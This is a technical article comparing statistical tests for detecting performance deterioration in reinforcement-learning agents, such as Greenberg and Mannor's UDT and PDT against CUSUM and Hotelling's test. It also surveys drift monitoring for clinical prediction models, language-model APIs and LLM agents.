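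Real rewards are often far from normal, so Greenberg and Mannor also prove a weaker result without that assumption. They consider a window of K episodes and a fall of ε/√K. The fall has to shrink as the window grows, because otherwise the power of both tests would approach 100% and there would be nothing to compare. By the central limit theorem, the two weighted sums become approximately normal in long windows, and the powers at a 5% false alarm rate approach

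Mean: Φ(εT / √(**1**′Σ**1**) − 1.645)

UDT: Φ(ε√(**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**) − 1.645).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that UDT is at least as good as the Mean test, though some other test might be better still. The guarantee requires rewards to fall equally at every time-step and applies to long windows, so an operator can't rely on it with four episodes of very skewed rewards.

### The gain over the simple mean

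The squared ratio of the two terms that contain ε is the gain,

G² = (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)(**1**′Σ**1**) / T².

In the two-part example, G² is 1.01 × 101 / 4 = 25.5. Because power depends on the square root of the number of episodes, the Mean test needs G² times as many episodes as UDT. It would need 102 episodes to reach the 64% power that UDT reaches with four. The scaled sum and Hotelling's test would each need about seven.

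If the rewards within an episode are i.i.d. with variance σ², then **1**′Σ⁻¹**1** is T/σ² and **1**′Σ**1** is Tσ². Their product is T², so G² = 1. All the weights are equal, so UDT is the Mean test. For independent rewards with different variances, G² is the average variance multiplied by the average inverse variance, here 50.5 × 0.505. G² grows quickly as the variances spread out. For two parts with variances 1 and 4, it would be only 1.56.

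Greenberg and Mannor rewrite G² as 1 plus a weighted sum of the squared differences between the eigenvalues of Σ, and conclude that the gain rises as the eigenvalues become more unequal. Their proof assumes that all the weights are positive, but some can be zero. In the earlier example of two halves of an episode with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, yet the row sums of the inverse matrix are equal, so UDT is again the Mean test and G² is exactly 1. There is no gain whenever all the row sums of Σ are equal. Computing G² from the reference data is therefore a better way to judge whether UDT is worth using than looking at the eigenvalues.

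### The same signal in 40 dimensions

Hotelling's test came close to the scaled sum in the two-part example, but that example had only two dimensions. Suppose an episode has 40 independent parts, each with a variance of 1, and each mean falls by 0.159. Over four episodes the total signal is 4 × 40 × 0.159² = 4.04, the same as before. After the fall, T² averages 44 with a standard deviation of nearly 10, while the threshold for 40 dimensions is 55.8, so the power is only about 12%. With 10 parts and the same total signal, the power would be 22%.

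UDT still has a power of 64% because it adds up all 40 small falls and compares the total with a single threshold. The Mean test has the same power because the two tests are identical when the parts are equally noisy, as they are here. The Mean test is therefore better than Hotelling's test when many equally noisy parts fall together, the reverse of their ranking when the parts differ greatly in noise.

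### When the fall is not uniform

UDT's advantage in the two-part example also depends on both parts falling by the same amount. The table gives each test's power for other changes, still with four episodes and variances of 1 and 100.

| Change in the means | Mean | Scaled sum | Hotelling | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts fall by 1 | 11% | 46% | 42% | 64% |
| Quiet part falls by 1, noisy part by 10 | 71% | 88% | 72% | 71% |
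| Only the noisy part falls, by 10 | 64% | 41% | 42% | 7% |
| Quiet part rises by 0.5, noisy part falls by 10 | 60% | 17% | 50% | under 1% |

When the change δ is known in advance, the best weights are Σ⁻¹δ. If each part falls by one of its own standard deviations, the scaled sum uses these weights and beats UDT by 17 points.

Statisticians who analyse clinical trials usually assume that a treatment has an equal effect on every outcome in standard deviations, because an equal effect in raw units would be meaningless for outcomes such as blood pressure and walking distance. In *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984), P. C. O'Brien proposed tests for treatments that ought to improve several outcomes at once. His ordinary least squares (OLS) test is the scaled sum. His generalised least squares (GLS) test takes its weights from the row sums of the inverse correlation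 matrix. It has the same form as UDT, but UDT assumes an equal effect in raw units. That assumption can make sense for rewards at different time-steps, since they share a unit and a higher fixed penalty per action might well lower them all by a similar amount. But a fault that makes an agent clumsier could easily lower rewards more at time-steps where they already vary a lot, and then the scaled sum may be the better choice.

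In the last row of the table, the return falls by 9.5, nearly five times as much as in the first row. The Mean test detects this more than half the time. UDT multiplies the noisy part's fall of 10 by 0.01, which leaves 0.1, and the quiet part's rise of 0.5 outweighs it. The weighted sum goes up, so UDT is less likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed, and collecting more episodes makes an alarm even less likely.

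Correlation can even make a weight negative. If the two parts had a correlation of 0.5, UDT's weights would be 1.27 and −0.05. A poor result in the noisy part would then suggest that the quiet part had also scored low by chance, and the test would correct for this. When both parts really fall by 1, the correction raises the power from 64% to 71%. But if the agent improves by 0.1 in the quiet part and by 10 in the noisy one, the weighted sum falls, and UDT raises a false alarm 18% of the time.

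The GLS test has the same defect. Montgomery and Mahnken (2020) point out in *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* that it can declare an improvement when every outcome has got worse. Like Logan and Tamhane, they report that statisticians usually prefer the OLS test, partly for this reason and partly because estimating the correlations makes the GLS test's false alarm rate unreliable in small trials. This unreliability matters less for an operator with thousands of reference episodes and thresholds set by BFAR. But more data doesn't remove the negative weights, so the weights are worth checking before deploying UDT.

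### Summing only the lowest time-steps

Greenberg and Mannor derived a second test, the Partial Degradation Test (PDT), for faults that affect only some of an episode. It assumes that an unknown set of m time-steps falls by ε and that the others don't change. The likelihood-ratio test would have to try every possible set and keep the one that minimises

a′Σ⁻¹d + ½ε a′Σ⁻¹a,

where a has a 1 for each time-step in the set and a 0 for the others. For 36 of the 40 intervals in a HalfCheetah episode, there are 91,390 sets. If ε is small, the second term hardly matters, and without it the search is easy:

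1. Subtract the reference means from the rewards and multiply by Σ⁻¹, which gives one transformed value per time-step.
2. Add up each time-step's transformed values over all the episodes in the window.
3. Sort these totals and add up the m lowest. An alarm goes off if the result is below the threshold.

When m = T, PDT is the same as UDT. With a smaller m, PDT leaves out the time-steps that look best, so an improvement in a few of them can't hide a decline in the rest. For normal rewards, the power lost by dropping the second term shrinks at least in proportion to ε. The approximation may be worse for large falls, but those are easy to detect anyway.

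The procedure resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. Analysts often apply CVaR to the worst 5% or less. Greenberg and Mannor kept 90% of the time-steps, because a fault may affect most of an episode and keeping fewer would discard useful data.

Suppose an episode has ten independent time-steps with a variance of 1, nine of which fall by 0.5 while the tenth rises by 2.5. Over four episodes, UDT detects this about 35% of the time. PDT with m = 9 nearly always drops the tenth time-step and detects the fall about 82% of the time. Hotelling's test would almost always raise an alarm, but mainly because of the rise, which would usually trigger an alarm on its own. If all ten time-steps fall by 0.5 instead, PDT does almost as well as UDT, detecting the fall 93% of the time compared with 94%.

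PDT still misses the deterioration in the two-part example. With m = 1, the test uses only the part with the lower transformed value, so it leaves out the quiet part's improvement, but the noisy part's decline is too small on the transformed scale to trigger an alarm. In a healthy system, the average transformed value has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the quiet part and only 0.05 for the noisy part, so the quiet part determines the threshold, which is about −0.82. When the noisy part falls by 10, its transformed value drops to about −0.1, far above the threshold.

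An operator who can't rule out such a change could run UDT and the Mean test together. With a Bonferroni correction, the pair would detect the uniform fall at least 52% of the time, compared with 64% for UDT alone. It would detect the mixed change at least 47% of the time, compared with under 1% for UDT alone.

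## The comparison on simulated control agents

Greenberg and Mannor presented their comparison at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2021. They compared the Mean test, CUSUM and Hotelling's test with their own UDT, PDT and combined test on simulated agents whose environments they had altered. Their tests detected most of the changes faster and more often than the other three, but part of this lead comes from the choice of changes and the settings of the other three.

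### Three frozen agents

Greenberg and Mannor used the learning algorithm A2C (advantage actor-critic) to train an agent for each of three standard simulations. In A2C, one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. They then froze the agents and recorded the reference episodes.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a pole pointing upwards | Run as fast as possible | Walk without falling |
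| Time-steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Time-steps averaged into one value | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Tests per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Episodes per test block | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Lookback windows (episodes) | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| What they changed | Control cost, action noise, pole length, pole mass | Control cost, mass, gravity | Control cost, leg size |

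The control cost grows with the square of the force the agent applies. Action noise is a random error added to every action. Some of the changes, such as a shorter pole, don't necessarily make the task harder, but Greenberg and Mannor still expected them to hurt performance because the agent had learned to control a different pole and could not retrain.

For each change, the researchers recorded 100 test blocks, containing 5,000 altered episodes in HalfCheetah and 3,000 in each of the other two simulations. They put randomly chosen healthy episodes before each block so that the lookback windows were full of healthy episodes when the change came. The change was therefore sudden and permanent, as CUSUM's theory assumes. The tests ran until they raised an alarm or the block ended. The long window was the same length as the block, so it still contained some healthy episodes until the very end.

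The detection rate is the share of the 100 blocks in which a test raised an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor also report the average time to detection, but only over the blocks with an alarm, which can make a weak test look faster than it is. If a test raises an alarm in 10 of the 100 blocks, those are likely to be the blocks where the agent happened to do worst early on, and the average leaves out the other 90. But the tests with high detection rates usually had short detection times too, so the two measures mostly give the same ranking.

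Besides this sequential monitoring, they ran individual tests, each of which produced one decision from the first part of a block.

### How they set up the tests

Greenberg and Mannor used BFAR to set every threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm per block. For CUSUM, they scaled each value by the reference standard deviation for its position in the episode and set the allowance, k, at 0.5, the only value for which they report results. They also tried a single scale for the whole episode and no scaling, but neither improved CUSUM's results.

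They extended Hotelling's test to windows that end partway through an episode. There are two natural ways to apply it to a window of several episodes. One is to average the episodes position by position and test the resulting vector, which has 40 entries in HalfCheetah. The other is to treat the whole window as one long vector, which has 200 entries for five episodes. Their short description fits the first way better but doesn't rule out the second, and the choice greatly affects power. If the data are normal and a fall in rewards raises the expected value of T² by 20 over five episodes, the averaged version detects the fall about 61% of the time and the long-vector version about 26%.

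The combined test, called the Mixed Degradation Test (MDT), uses the smallest p-value among its component tests. The paper's appendix lists these as the Mean test and PDT, but Greenberg's summary describes MDT as a mix of PDT and "standard tests", which suggests that it may also have included CUSUM or Hotelling's test. Anyone replicating the method would need to know which tests were included, because each extra one makes the threshold stricter.

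### False alarms

On unaltered environments, all the tests raised false alarms in about 5% of blocks, as intended. BFAR used only the reference episodes and the test blocks were new, so this is a fair check of the thresholds, though not a very precise one. With 100 blocks, a test whose true false alarm rate is 5% will raise between 1 and 10 false alarms about 98% of the time, so a count close to 5 doesn't rule out a true rate of 7% or 8%.

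The check also couldn't test BFAR's assumption that episodes are independent, because the simulator guarantees that they are. It does show that rewards within an episode didn't make the thresholds inaccurate, even though they were strongly correlated and far from normally distributed. It also shows that the baselines' poor results elsewhere weren't caused by thresholds that were much too strict.

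### Higher control costs and noisy actions

UDT, PDT and MDT detected the raised control cost in all three simulations, and noisy actions in Pendulum, in every block and usually within a few episodes. The Mean test, CUSUM and Hotelling's test had very poor detection rates for these changes. When a test succeeds in 100 blocks out of 100, its true detection rate is very likely above 96%. A test that raises an alarm in 5 blocks out of 100 has detected nothing, because it would raise about that many alarms even if performance had not deteriorated.

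Slight changes took longer to detect. In the conference slides *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021), MDT has a 40% chance of detecting a deterioration within 10,000 time-steps. This figure must be for HalfCheetah, where 10,000 time-steps are 10 episodes, because a whole block in the other two simulations had only 6,000 time-steps. It is probably for the 10% rise in control cost, which the tests needed the long window to detect.

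A higher control cost is an unusual kind of fault, because it doesn't change what the agent does. The simulated body moves as before, and a frozen agent's actions don't depend on its rewards. The only change is that the reward at each time-step drops by an amount proportional to the agent's effort. If the effort is fairly steady, the rewards fall by about the same amount throughout the episode, which is the case UDT was designed for. Greenberg and Mannor give action costs as an example of a change that fits UDT's assumption. So the experiment shows that UDT works very well when its assumption roughly holds, even though the rewards are neither normal nor independent. It is weaker evidence of how well UDT detects faults that make an agent slip or stumble.

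The Mean test did not detect any of the rises in Pendulum's control cost, even when the cost reached 300% of its original value. This is a minor failure, because the rises have little effect on the agent's reward. In OpenAI's code for Pendulum, the control cost is 0.001 times the square of the torque, and the torque can't exceed 2, so the cost is at most 0.004 per time-step. Tripling it lowers the reward by at most another 0.008 per time-step, or 1.6 over an episode of 200 time-steps. The agent loses about 9.9 for every time-step in which the pole hangs straight down. The pole starts each episode at a random angle, and one extra time-step near the bottom lowers the reward by more than the tripled control cost does over the whole episode.

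UDT can detect such a small fall because most of the noise is in one part of the episode. In Pendulum, the rewards before about time-step 90 are on a far larger scale than those after it, presumably because the agent is still swinging the pole up. After that the pole stays upright and the reward hardly varies, so even a tiny fall is detectable. The variances at different time-steps can differ by five orders of magnitude. Suppose 9 of the 20 averaged values in an episode had 100,000 times the variance of the other 11, and all 20 were independent. The gain, G², would then be nearly 25,000, so the Mean test would need about 25,000 times as many episodes as UDT to detect a uniform fall. The real gain also depends on the correlations, but a gain of this size makes it plausible that the Mean test would detect nothing in 30 episodes.

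An operator may or may not want an alarm for a loss of 1.6. Such an alarm might be useful if it reveals, long before the return suffers, that a worn motor needs more effort to do the same work. But a monitor this sensitive will also reliably react to harmless differences between the reference period and the present. Greenberg and Mannor suggest future research on a version that tolerates a small deterioration.

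### When more data made the baselines worse

In the individual tests on HalfCheetah, the Mean test and CUSUM sometimes did better with the first 100 time-steps of one episode than with the whole episode, or even with ten episodes. Hotelling's test also did better near the start of the first episode than later in it. Greenberg describes detection rates that drop during the first episode and don't fully recover after many more episodes. UDT and PDT usually improved with more data, as a statistical test should.

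In HalfCheetah, the first 4 of the 40 averaged values, which cover the first 100 time-steps, are less noisy than the rest. This is physically plausible, since the simulated cheetah starts every episode in almost the same position and its runs increasingly differ over time. The Mean test gives the noisy later values the same weight as the early ones.

Ten episodes can be no more useful for detecting a drop in rewards than the first 100 time-steps of one episode if the rest of each episode is noisy enough. Suppose the rewards fall by the same amount throughout. If all 40 values in an episode are independent, the last 36 need a standard deviation about 10.5 times that of the first 4. If the values within each part are perfectly correlated, 3.5 times is enough, because their noise no longer averages out. HalfCheetah's rewards are strongly correlated over hundreds of time-steps, so the effect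 doesn't require an extreme difference in noise.

CUSUM's scaling should protect it from this by shrinking the noisy values, but the allowance undoes much of the benefit. Suppose the fall is 1.5 standard deviations in each of the first 4 values and 0.15 in each of the other 36. With an allowance of k = 0.5, the sum climbs by 1 per value over the first 4 and reaches about 4 after 100 time-steps. It then tends to drop by 0.35 per value for the rest of the episode, so it is usually back near zero about 290 time-steps later. The evidence from one episode is therefore gone before the next begins, which leaves CUSUM with little of the memory that is its main advantage over a window.

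Hotelling's test loses power during the first episode for a different reason. Most of the signal comes in the first 4 values, and the other 36 add little signal but raise the threshold. If the fall adds 4 to the expected T² in both cases, the test's power is about 32% with 4 values and 12% with 40. Averaging over several episodes should raise the power, since the signal grows with the number of episodes while the threshold stays the same. With five episodes, the power would be the 61% calculated above. If the detection rate stayed low over many episodes, that would suggest the test treated the window as one long vector.

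### Shorter and longer poles

The changes to the pole in Pendulum were a harder case for the covariance-based tests. Shortening the pole slightly lowered rewards in the quiet time-steps but could raise the average reward over the whole episode. The covariance-based tests detected the slight drop. Greenberg and Mannor count this as a strength, because it lets an operator notice a slight change in the environment before it becomes harmful. But they define the problem as detecting whether rewards have become smaller, and an operator who judges the agent by its return would call this detection a false alarm.

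With a longer pole, by contrast, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and UDT failed. PDT was more robust when Greenberg and Mannor increased the gravity in HalfCheetah, but in Pendulum the weights differed so extremely that it failed in the same way as in the earlier two-part example.

MDT was the only test that worked adequately for every change in the comparison. It was not far behind the Mean test or PDT in any scenario, so its stricter threshold reduced its performance only slightly. The result supports running the Mean test alongside a covariance-based test rather than replacing the Mean test with one.

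But MDT can still miss a change that is too small for the Mean test and has the wrong pattern for the weighted test, UDT. In the two-part example, with variances of 1 and 100, if the quiet part improves by 0.1 and the noisy part falls by 3, the return drops by 2.9, more than in the uniform fall. Over four episodes, the Mean test alone detects this drop 14% of the time, and UDT detects it less often than its false alarm rate. MDT, which runs both tests with a Bonferroni correction, detects it about 10% of the time at most.

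### How many reference episodes the weights need

The main HalfCheetah results use 10,000 reference episodes, and few operators will have that many. Greenberg and Mannor therefore repeated some of the individual tests with reference sets of 100 to 10,000 episodes. With 100, UDT already gave its largest weights to the first time-steps, although some of the later weights were noisy. With 300, the false alarm rate was reliable. The results with 3,000 were almost the same as with 10,000. UDT's power to detect a 30% rise in control cost and a 10% reduction in gravity was similar for all sizes of reference set.

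That last finding is surprising, since poorly estimated weights ought to reduce power. The table gives a rough calculation for 40 normally distributed values per episode. The second column is the number of extra test episodes UDT needs to make up for errors in its weights. The third is the actual false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test when the operator uses the same reference episodes to estimate the weights and set the threshold.

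| Reference episodes | Extra test episodes needed | Real false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 16% |
| 300 | 15% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | under 1% | 5% |

With 100 reference episodes, the weights are worse, but the threshold is also too loose, which raises the detection rate. The two errors may have roughly cancelled out, or both changes may have been easy enough to detect with mediocre weights. Either way, similar detection rates don't mean that 100 episodes are as good as 10,000. The false alarm rate is a better guide, and for HalfCheetah it suggests using at least 300 reference episodes for an individual test.

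The check covered only UDT. Hotelling's test, which is sensitive to errors in all 40 directions, would probably be affected more by a small reference set. The main comparison used enough data to avoid this problem. An operator with a few hundred episodes would have even less reason to choose Hotelling's test than the published results suggest.

### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Greenberg and Mannor invented the tests that were compared with the baselines, and they also chose the baselines' settings. They took some care over this, using the same procedure to set every test's threshold and scaling CUSUM in three ways, but their choice of k = 0.5 for CUSUM is doubtful.

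That allowance suits a fall of about one standard deviation in each value. In HalfCheetah, CUSUM adds 40 values per episode. If the values were independent, a fall of one standard deviation in each would lower the episode's return by more than six of its own standard deviations, which even an insensitive test could detect. After a fall of less than half a standard deviation per value, CUSUM's sum would still tend to drift downwards.

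Suppose the values are independent and normal, and each falls by 0.1 standard deviations, which lowers the return by 0.63 of its standard deviation. With a 5% false alarm rate per 50 episodes, Siegmund's approximation gives CUSUM an average delay of about 210 episodes when k = 0.5. It would raise an alarm in only about 21% of 50-episode blocks. With k = 0.05, the right allowance for this fall, the average delay would be about 22 episodes. A poor choice of k could therefore by itself explain a very low detection rate.

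The real rewards are correlated, which makes k = 0.5 more reasonable than it would be for independent values. In the extreme case, all 40 values in an episode would be the same number of standard deviations from their means. Each episode would then move the sum by 40 equal steps, and CUSUM would behave like a test on whole episodes with an allowance of 0.5. That allowance suits a fall of one standard deviation in the return and is an ordinary choice in quality control. HalfCheetah lies somewhere between independence and this extreme, so k = 0.5 was probably too high for slight changes, but by less than the calculation for independent values suggests. This argument is based on the test's formula, and Greenberg and Mannor's results neither confirm nor refute it. Their code is public, so someone could check it by rerunning CUSUM with several smaller allowances.

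UDT weights the rewards differently from the CUSUM in the experiment and uses fixed windows instead of a running sum, so the CUSUM's poor results don't show that accumulating evidence is a bad idea. A more informative baseline would be a CUSUM of each episode's UDT weighted sum, which is Healy's chart for a uniform fall. On independent data, a CUSUM with a suitable allowance is about as fast as a well-chosen window, so this baseline might match UDT, and the operator wouldn't have to choose a window.

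The objection to k applies only to CUSUM. The Mean test's only comparable setting is its windows, and UDT used the same ones. The earlier power calculations already predict that the Mean test and Hotelling's test will detect a fall less often than UDT when all the rewards fall together and the noise is this uneven. For the signal in the five-episode example, UDT would detect a uniform fall more than 99% of the time, compared with 61% for the averaged version of Hotelling's test. UDT's ranking above these two tests for a uniform fall is therefore credible, even if the size of its lead depends on the simulation.

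The experiment also used only one learning algorithm and three simulations. The 100 blocks for each change had different random starting conditions, but the same frozen agent produced them all. Another agent's performance might vary at different points in the episode. Because UDT's weights come from that variation, both its advantage and the changes it misses could be different. All the changes were abrupt, so the results provide little evidence about slow wear, where an agent loses a little performance in every episode and a long window mixes mild deterioration with severe.

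No other group appears to have published a replication or a rerun of the three baselines on the same simulations, but research on the general problem has continued. *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a detector that tracks an agent's performance and updates its estimate of whether the environment has changed. It also introduces hindsight approximate reward, a measure that requires only the agent's states and actions. This measure could help when a deployed system has no reliable reward signal, whereas every test in the 2021 experiment had one. It would probably not respond to a higher control cost, because that changes neither the states nor the actions.

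## Use on prediction models, language models and changing environments

A simulator provides an exact reward at every time-step. Hospitals and companies that run language models rarely have one, so they monitor substitutes such as forecast errors, benchmark scores or the number of steps an agent takes. Most studies of this kind of monitoring use CUSUM. Few use Hotelling's test, and hardly any compare the two on the same data.

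### Page-Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

Machine-learning researchers developed their own tests for streams of predictions. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) lists the Page-Hinkley test (1971), DDM (2004) and ADWIN (2007) alongside CUSUM as standard detectors.

For each result, the Page-Hinkley test takes the shortfall from the average of all results so far, subtracts an allowance, and adds the difference to a running sum. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds its lowest value so far by a set threshold. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, so the test is a CUSUM that uses a running average instead of a reference mean. The operator needs no reference data, but the running average moves toward the new results after a change, so a slow decline may never trigger an alarm.

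DDM, the Drift Detection Method, follows a classifier's error rate. After i predictions with an error rate of p, the standard deviation is s = √(p(1 − p) / i). DDM remembers the moment when p + s was lowest and raises an alarm when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

Because p covers every prediction since the start, new failures raise it less after a long healthy record. For the agent whose pass rate falls from 80% to 75%, ignoring chance variation, DDM needs about 1,430 tasks to detect a fall that comes after 1,000 healthy tasks, and about 2,000 to detect one that comes after 10,000. The pass/fail CUSUM needed about 690 in either case, though the two tests have different false alarm rates.

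ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold that allows for chance, it drops the older part. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so the operator does not have to choose its length, as they would for the Mean test. Şenol's first version of ADWIN left a variance term out of the threshold formula and never raised an alarm.

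### Clinical and other prediction models

A clinical risk model predicts each patient's probability of an event, such as death. The model is calibrated if events occur as often as it predicts, for example in 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) proposes a CUSUM that shows whether and when a model loses calibration, and demonstrates it in simulations and on an image classifier. The method is related to a chart by Steiner and colleagues, in which the size of each step depends on the patient's predicted risk, p. When the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds ln(2 / (1 + p)) to the sum and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). A death at a predicted risk of 10% adds 0.60, while one at 50% adds only 0.29 because it is less surprising.

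*KAISEN* (2026) reports false alarms and detection delay in unusual detail. It applies a one-sided CUSUM to a fairness gap, the difference in a clinical model's performance between patient groups, and introduces a change in each of 48 runs. Each window contains roughly 1,200 patients.

| Alarm threshold | ARL with no change | Changes detected | Mean delay when detected | Patients scored before the alarm |
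|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 10 windows | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows | about 1,800 |
| 8σ | 52 windows | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows | about 3,400 |

The higher threshold cuts false alarms to less than a fifth, but the deteriorated model scores about 1,600 more patients before it is detected. The true number is higher because the average delay leaves out missed changes, as in Greenberg and Mannor's experiment. The figures for the lower threshold also look slightly too good because, with a false alarm every ten windows, some of the 41 detections may be false alarms that happened to come after the change. *KAISEN* advises against simply aiming for zero false alarms and recommends weighing the clinical harm of delay against the work of reviewing alarms.

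A CUSUM can also measure the distance from a required standard instead of from past performance. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) does this for 21 combinations of model and dataset, after an adjustment meant to bring each fairness gap below 0.1. The monitor flagged nine combinations within two steps, because the adjustment had never worked for them. It flagged five more seven to eight steps into a simulated shift and never flagged the other seven. In one of these, the gap rose from 0.010 to a peak near 0.13 but didn't exceed the standard by enough, or for long enough, to trigger an alarm. A CUSUM against past performance would have been more likely to detect that rise, but it would have treated the nine failed adjustments as normal.

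For breast-cancer detection, the natural signal to monitor is sensitivity, the share of cancers that the system finds. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that CUSUM detected a lasting drop in sensitivity with few false alarms and a short average delay. In screening, the delay could still be long in calendar time, because only women with cancer count towards sensitivity. The Mean test needed about 420 results from women with cancer to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, collecting that many results requires screening about 70,000 women.

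Partial changes take longer to detect. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, which checks where each outcome falls within the model's predicted distribution. In one test, the drift began in part of the data and expanded. PITMonitor raised an alarm in 96.2% of trials, but after 1,919 observations on average. Like Hotelling's test, it can't distinguish improvement from deterioration.

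*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of 3D printing, applies Hotelling's T² to the score vector. This vector has one entry for each model parameter, which measures how a change in that parameter would affect the fit to the latest observation. The method smooths these vectors with a MEWMA, and a high T² pauses monitoring and starts fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to get a vector from a model that makes only one prediction at a time. But an alarm means that the parameters no longer fit, and the predictions may not have become much worse.

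### Language-model services

The simplest way to monitor a language model is to run the same benchmark again. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how much an operator gains by comparing the answers question by question. They use a form of McNemar's test from 1947, which ignores every question that both versions get right or both get wrong. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the model has deteriorated when b is larger than a fair coin would produce in b + c tosses. When accuracy hasn't changed, the variance of the measured difference is

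(share of questions whose result flipped) / (number of questions).

Kübler and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,282 questions, with and without storing part of its working memory in 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit storage lowered accuracy from 57.15% to 56.87%, and 4.18% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.0418 / 20,282), or 0.14 percentage points, so the fall is about two standard errors. If the two runs had used different questions, the standard error would have been 0.49 points, and the operator would have needed about twelve times as many questions for the same precision.

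However, the evidence for this drop is weak. Kübler and colleagues report a deterioration if any of three versions of the test has a p-value below 5%, and the smallest here was 2.5%. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would require a p-value below 1.7%. They have stronger evidence for a smaller Llama model, which lost 0.79 points with a p-value of about 0.00002. Their baseline, a rule of thumb that ignores losses of up to 2 points, would have missed both. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results flipped even when they only reran the model or changed the hardware or serving software, so flips alone aren't a sign of deterioration.

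This is a one-off comparison. If an operator repeats it every day, false alarms will accumulate. Comparing every run with the same baseline run also makes the daily results correlated, because a question that the model got right by luck in the baseline will bias every later comparison towards showing a decline. Averaging several baseline runs for each question would reduce this effect.

Customers can monitor a service from outside, but they usually learn only that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 endpoints (addresses where customers can query a model) from 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. It tracked the probability the model gave to a single token, a word or piece of a word. The monitor flagged a change when the test statistic was high both in absolute terms and relative to its running mean and standard deviation over 100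 samples. Requiring both makes sense at this scale, because a three-standard-deviation rule alone, applied to 189 hourly tests, would produce about 12 false alarms a day even if the statistics were independent and normally distributed.

Nobody knows how many of the detected changes were real. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly. The study therefore can't measure false alarms or detection delay in live services. Researchers can measure both by altering a model themselves, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes such experiments with fine-tuned and pruned models. Its aim is also to detect any change in the model, including an improvement.

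### Alarms during a language-model task

A monitor can watch an agent during a long task, before the result is known. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent failed 71 of them. At each step, the monitor standardises six signals, including output length, unexpected screen changes and phrases such as "going in circles", and feeds their sum to a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5. They set the threshold using only successful runs. The table compares the share of failed runs in which this monitor and two baselines raised an alarm. One baseline is a CUSUM of output tokens, and the other raises an alarm when a run exceeds a set number of steps.

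| Permitted false alarm rate per run | CURA | CUSUM of tokens | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

At the 10% level, CURA's lead is about five of the 71 failures, so a second sample could easily shrink or erase it. Its lead over the token CUSUM at the 20% level is more convincing. At the 10% level, the alarms on the original runs came a median of 31 steps before the end, early enough for someone to step in. The monitor did best on tasks that involve several applications, where it caught 61% of failures. It caught none of the failures in the media player or on document tasks, where the agent tends to fail quickly and without obvious signs of trouble.

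*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares a CUSUM monitor with a memoryless one. The CUSUM monitor predicts each step's measurements from the earlier ones and accumulates the prediction errors. The memoryless monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of T² for a single observation. Dubey introduced faults into 1,002 runs. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate exceeded the memoryless monitor's by 9 percentage points when at most 3 steps remained after the fault, by 14 points with 4 to 8 steps, and by 40 points with 9 or more. On two sets of short runs, a memoryless distance ranked failures better than the CUSUM monitor.

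Dubey's two monitors also differ in how they score each step, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the CUSUM alone. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) separates the two effects. The task is to detect when a language model starts to make things up in a text, with an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens. A simple linear score for each token takes 30.8 tokens to detect this. A better score shortens the delay by 12.9 tokens, accumulating that score in a CUSUM shortens it by another 4.5, and a network that also uses the preceding text shortens it by a further 1.9, which is within the margin of error. Improving the score thus helped more than accumulating it. However, the permitted false alarm rate is so high that an accurate answer of 300 tokens would trigger an alarm about 95% of the time.

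A single conversation may be too short for any of these tests. Şenol had language models track a changing state, such as a budget, through 100-turn dialogues. With the whole conversation in context, the models' accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns. The decline began at the first turn, so the monitor had no period of normal performance to use as a baseline, and in most configurations no accuracy threshold met the 5% false-alarm target.

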